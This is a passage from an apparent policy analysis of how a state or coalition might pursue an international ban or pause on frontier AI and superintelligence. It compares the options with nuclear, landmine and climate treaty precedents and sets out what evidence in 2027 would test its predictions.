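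It probably also helps a little that companies build frontier AI, because a company can lose customers in a country that prohibits its product, and some AI executives have themselves asked for a coordinated slowdown. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects firms with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would lift a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. A company's home government may also take its side, as the US government did when Canada tried to tax American digital companies.

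The great powers may come to fear the technology themselves. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI bases his case for a treaty on this fear. The subheading of his essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) reads, "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States could lose a race, provoke a conflict that turns nuclear, or see AI itself win. It adds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

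A great power that feared frontier AI enough to stop would want every other country to stop too. It would then need signatures, as the superpowers did in 1968, but it might not need many. The superpowers wrote the main NPT draft between themselves, and no middle power took part in the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi. Fear in Washington and Beijing would make a ban much more likely, but mainly the states that could build frontier models or supply the chips would have a say in its wording.

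### Differences that make it harder

Nobody has settled what superintelligence is or how to tell that a system is getting close, and this weakens a demand whose main strength is simplicity. Finke describes a trade-off in which a condition that inspectors can check without argument tends to be a poor measure of the real danger. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft ban on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that many of its own numbers are only guesses.

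A prohibition can work without defining what it bans. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and almost every state has stopped testing. But seismometers around the world can detect any nuclear explosion large enough to matter, and no comparable system would reveal an AI training run. Even with seismometers, the United States has accused Russia and China of secretly conducting very small tests.

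The civilian benefits of AI also count against a ban, and even more against a pause on all frontier AI. Finke compares the gains lost by limiting AI to those lost through environmental regulation, and thinks this loss explains why most proposals to limit AI are temporary. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A government that takes this advice has a reason to want the next frontier model released.

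But a technology's benefits also give negotiators something to trade. The NPT offered help with nuclear energy to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The sponsors of a ban on superintelligence could offer something similar more easily than the sponsors of a general pause, because people could go on using the systems they have.

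Speed is a more serious problem. Canada's call for a landmine ban led to a signed treaty in 14 months, which was very fast, and the treaty took effect 15 months later. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took only about four months to build, and puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an AI treaty also took 29 months, a company could build seven such data centres one after another before it took effect. Washington would also resist pausing alone, because a one-year pause would be longer than the American lead.

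Supporters of an AI ban can fairly point out that outright bans have been negotiated faster than incremental treaties. States went from a committee vote to a finished nuclear ban in under nine months, while serious negotiations on a fissile material treaty, which advocates of a step-by-step approach favour, have not begun after three decades. But the landmine and nuclear bans moved quickly partly because the main possessors of those weapons had no power to delay them. An effective AI ban would need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, which no coalition could arrange without the agreement of both governments.

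Finke also found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, lists conditions that would end the whole treaty. A treaty that stopped AI development until it was safe would therefore be new. He recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing it, and four months' notice for any state that wanted to leave. That notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in another study.

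A fixed term would also benefit middle powers by bringing the great powers back to ask for a renewal, as the NPT's 25-year term did in 1995. Williams (2026) writes in *On Theories of Change* that making the treaty permanent reduced the non-nuclear states' leverage over disarmament. A pause with an expiry date might therefore be worth more to its sponsors than a permanent ban, as long as the great powers wanted it renewed.

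### One state calls for a ban alone

In 1997 Costa Rica gave the United Nations a model convention banning nuclear weapons, drafted by experts outside government. Williams notes that it never gained significant momentum, even after its supporters revived it ten years later. Pakistan's 2013 call for a ban on autonomous weapons did better. Within six months the CCW's members agreed to discuss the subject, though Pakistan later asked for less.

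A state that called for an AI ban on its own could probably get the subject onto an agenda within a year, but would have almost no effect on the wording of any text. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so the chance that it adopts any prohibition on AI development in 2027 looks lower than one in twenty.

A middle power that only calls for a pause or ban should lose little access. Washington suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand after New Zealand turned ships away, but it took no comparable step against Pakistan for a speech or against the Philippines for ratifying the nuclear ban treaty. Passing a law would be riskier. If Britain passed Sobel's bill and stopped Google DeepMind's work in London, it could expect trade threats within weeks, and Canada gave in to such threats after two days.

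A state that called for a pause or ban would probably start with majority support at home. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI is plausible in the countries with data, such as Britain and the United States, though most countries have very little data. Support from prominent people would also help. A former British defence secretary wrote for the think tank RUSI that the common-sense response is to prevent superintelligence outright, and more than 800 other public figures have signed a similar call.

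Support of this kind has rarely changed a government's position. Williams reports that the Swiss parliament instructed its government to join the nuclear ban after several favourable polls, but the government kept refusing. Campaigners say three-quarters of the British public wanted their government to join the 2017 talks, but it stayed away. Support would also fall once ministers or companies argued back, as it did in the American survey experiment on the nuclear ban.

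### A coalition announces a ban that waits for enough members

Amadori and his colleagues proposed this plan, and its closest precedent is the nuclear ban. The sponsors would write the text they wanted, because the United States and China would not be there to weaken it. The treaty would not take effect in 2027. The nuclear ban took more than three years to collect fifty ratifications, mostly from states that gave up nothing by joining.

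A threshold based on shares of world output and population is harder to meet than a simple count of countries, and it gives large states that delay ratifying more bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that produced 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. After the United States dropped out in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. India would be in a similar position if an AI ban needed ratification by countries with a fifth of the world's population.

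The coalition would lose access to the great powers, and its members' alliances would come under more strain than its diplomats would. Williams, who interviewed American officials for a paper published by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, disputes the claim that the nuclear powers organised a boycott of the nuclear-ban process. She found that the Americans were sometimes open to engagement but did not want NATO allies to take part. Her account comes from one side, but it matches Sweden's experience. An official inquiry there concluded that joining the ban treaty "would without any doubt prevent a possible future Swedish membership of NATO".

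South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold much of the chip supply chain but rely on American protection, so they would come under the same pressure. The threshold would also show Washington how small it had to keep the coalition. The most likely result for 2027 is a text signed by many countries that together control little of the chip supply.

Domestic support would be easiest to keep under this plan because members would give up nothing until the threshold was met. For the same reason, that support would be a poor predictor of what they would do afterwards. Finland and the Baltic states supported the landmine ban for years and left when they thought they might need mines.

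### A coalition opens with a ban and keeps a narrower rule in reserve

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft allows that governments might prefer smaller steps first, as long as those steps keep a later halt possible. Such a step could be compulsory testing before a company sells a model, or a limit on AI systems improving themselves without supervision.

The record contains one encouraging and one discouraging precedent for holding a smaller demand in reserve. The superpowers accepted regular NPT reviews partly as a substitute for disarmament measures they opposed. The majority in Geneva retreated repeatedly in November 2026 and still got only an instrument that Løvold describes as having "no clear content and no settled legal status". Unlike the superpowers negotiating the NPT, Russia did not need other governments' signatures in Geneva.

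A coalition on AI would currently be closer to the majority in Geneva, so it needs a reserve rule that works without American consent. Compulsory testing for any model sold in the members' markets would qualify. The great powers could refuse to endorse it, but their companies would still have to take the test or lose those customers. The coalition would probably get a voluntary text with the United States either way, but with such a rule it would probably also get binding standards among its own members.

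Britain, by contrast, wants an international agreement on AI before it passes a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact for the G20, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. If the G20 refuses, Britain will have no dedicated law of its own to fall back on.

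Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports that the White House opposes global governance of AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker, and a broker cannot easily demand a ban. Other governments could demand one and let Britain offer the Compact as the moderate alternative, much as India's demands in the 1960s made regular review conferences easier for the superpowers to accept.

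The coalition would probably keep its access to the great powers, since the states that asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons still chair meetings and draft texts. It would have more trouble at home. People who joined a campaign for a ban may see testing rules as a defeat, and they will be right to ask what happens if the great powers ignore those rules too. The collapse of the 13 practical steps on nuclear disarmament led several members of the New Agenda Coalition to turn towards the nuclear ban. Governments that explain the narrower rule early will find it easier to accept later, but they will also reveal to the great powers what they would settle for.

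### What would count against these predictions in 2027

| Posture | Text | Access to the great powers | Domestic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | The G20 or the UN adopts that state's prohibition, and the United States or China accepts it | Washington punishes the state for a speech, before it passes any law | Support survives American tariff threats or months of hostile messages |
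| Coalition with a threshold | The ban reaches its threshold, or an American or Chinese developer changes a training plan because of it | South Korea or the Netherlands joins without a dispute with Washington | Parliaments reject the ban although it costs nothing yet |
| Ban with a narrower rule in reserve | The United States accepts binding tests, or the coalition ends up with less than the Manchester Compact | The great powers shut the sponsors out of drafting | Campaigners accept the narrower rule without a split |

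Three sets of talks will supply most of the evidence. In the CCW, the experts start drafting their instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027. If Russia and the United States accept binding prohibitions sought by a majority whose signatures they do not need, the main pattern in the record does not hold. Chinese statements will be less informative, because CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes Beijing's support for a ban as on and off, while its armed forces try to automate nearly every part of warfare.

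The British government has not yet published its G20 plans. In a written answer of 27 November, the Foreign Office promised to give full details after the Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If Washington and Beijing both sign a Compact that makes independent checks compulsory, a modest opening demand will have won more from them than any opening demand for a ban has won from states that had the technology and did not need the ban's sponsors. If they sign only a voluntary text, the result will match the record of the military AI summits.

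Guterres's deadline for a global framework falls in November 2027. A framework with the power to halt development would be evidence against the low expectations in this section, especially if a few governments had publicly called for a ban first. A framework without the United States would look more like the nuclear ban. If no government calls for a ban, the outcome in 2027 will not be a test of any of the three postures, and a failed Compact would not show that calling for a ban would have worked better.
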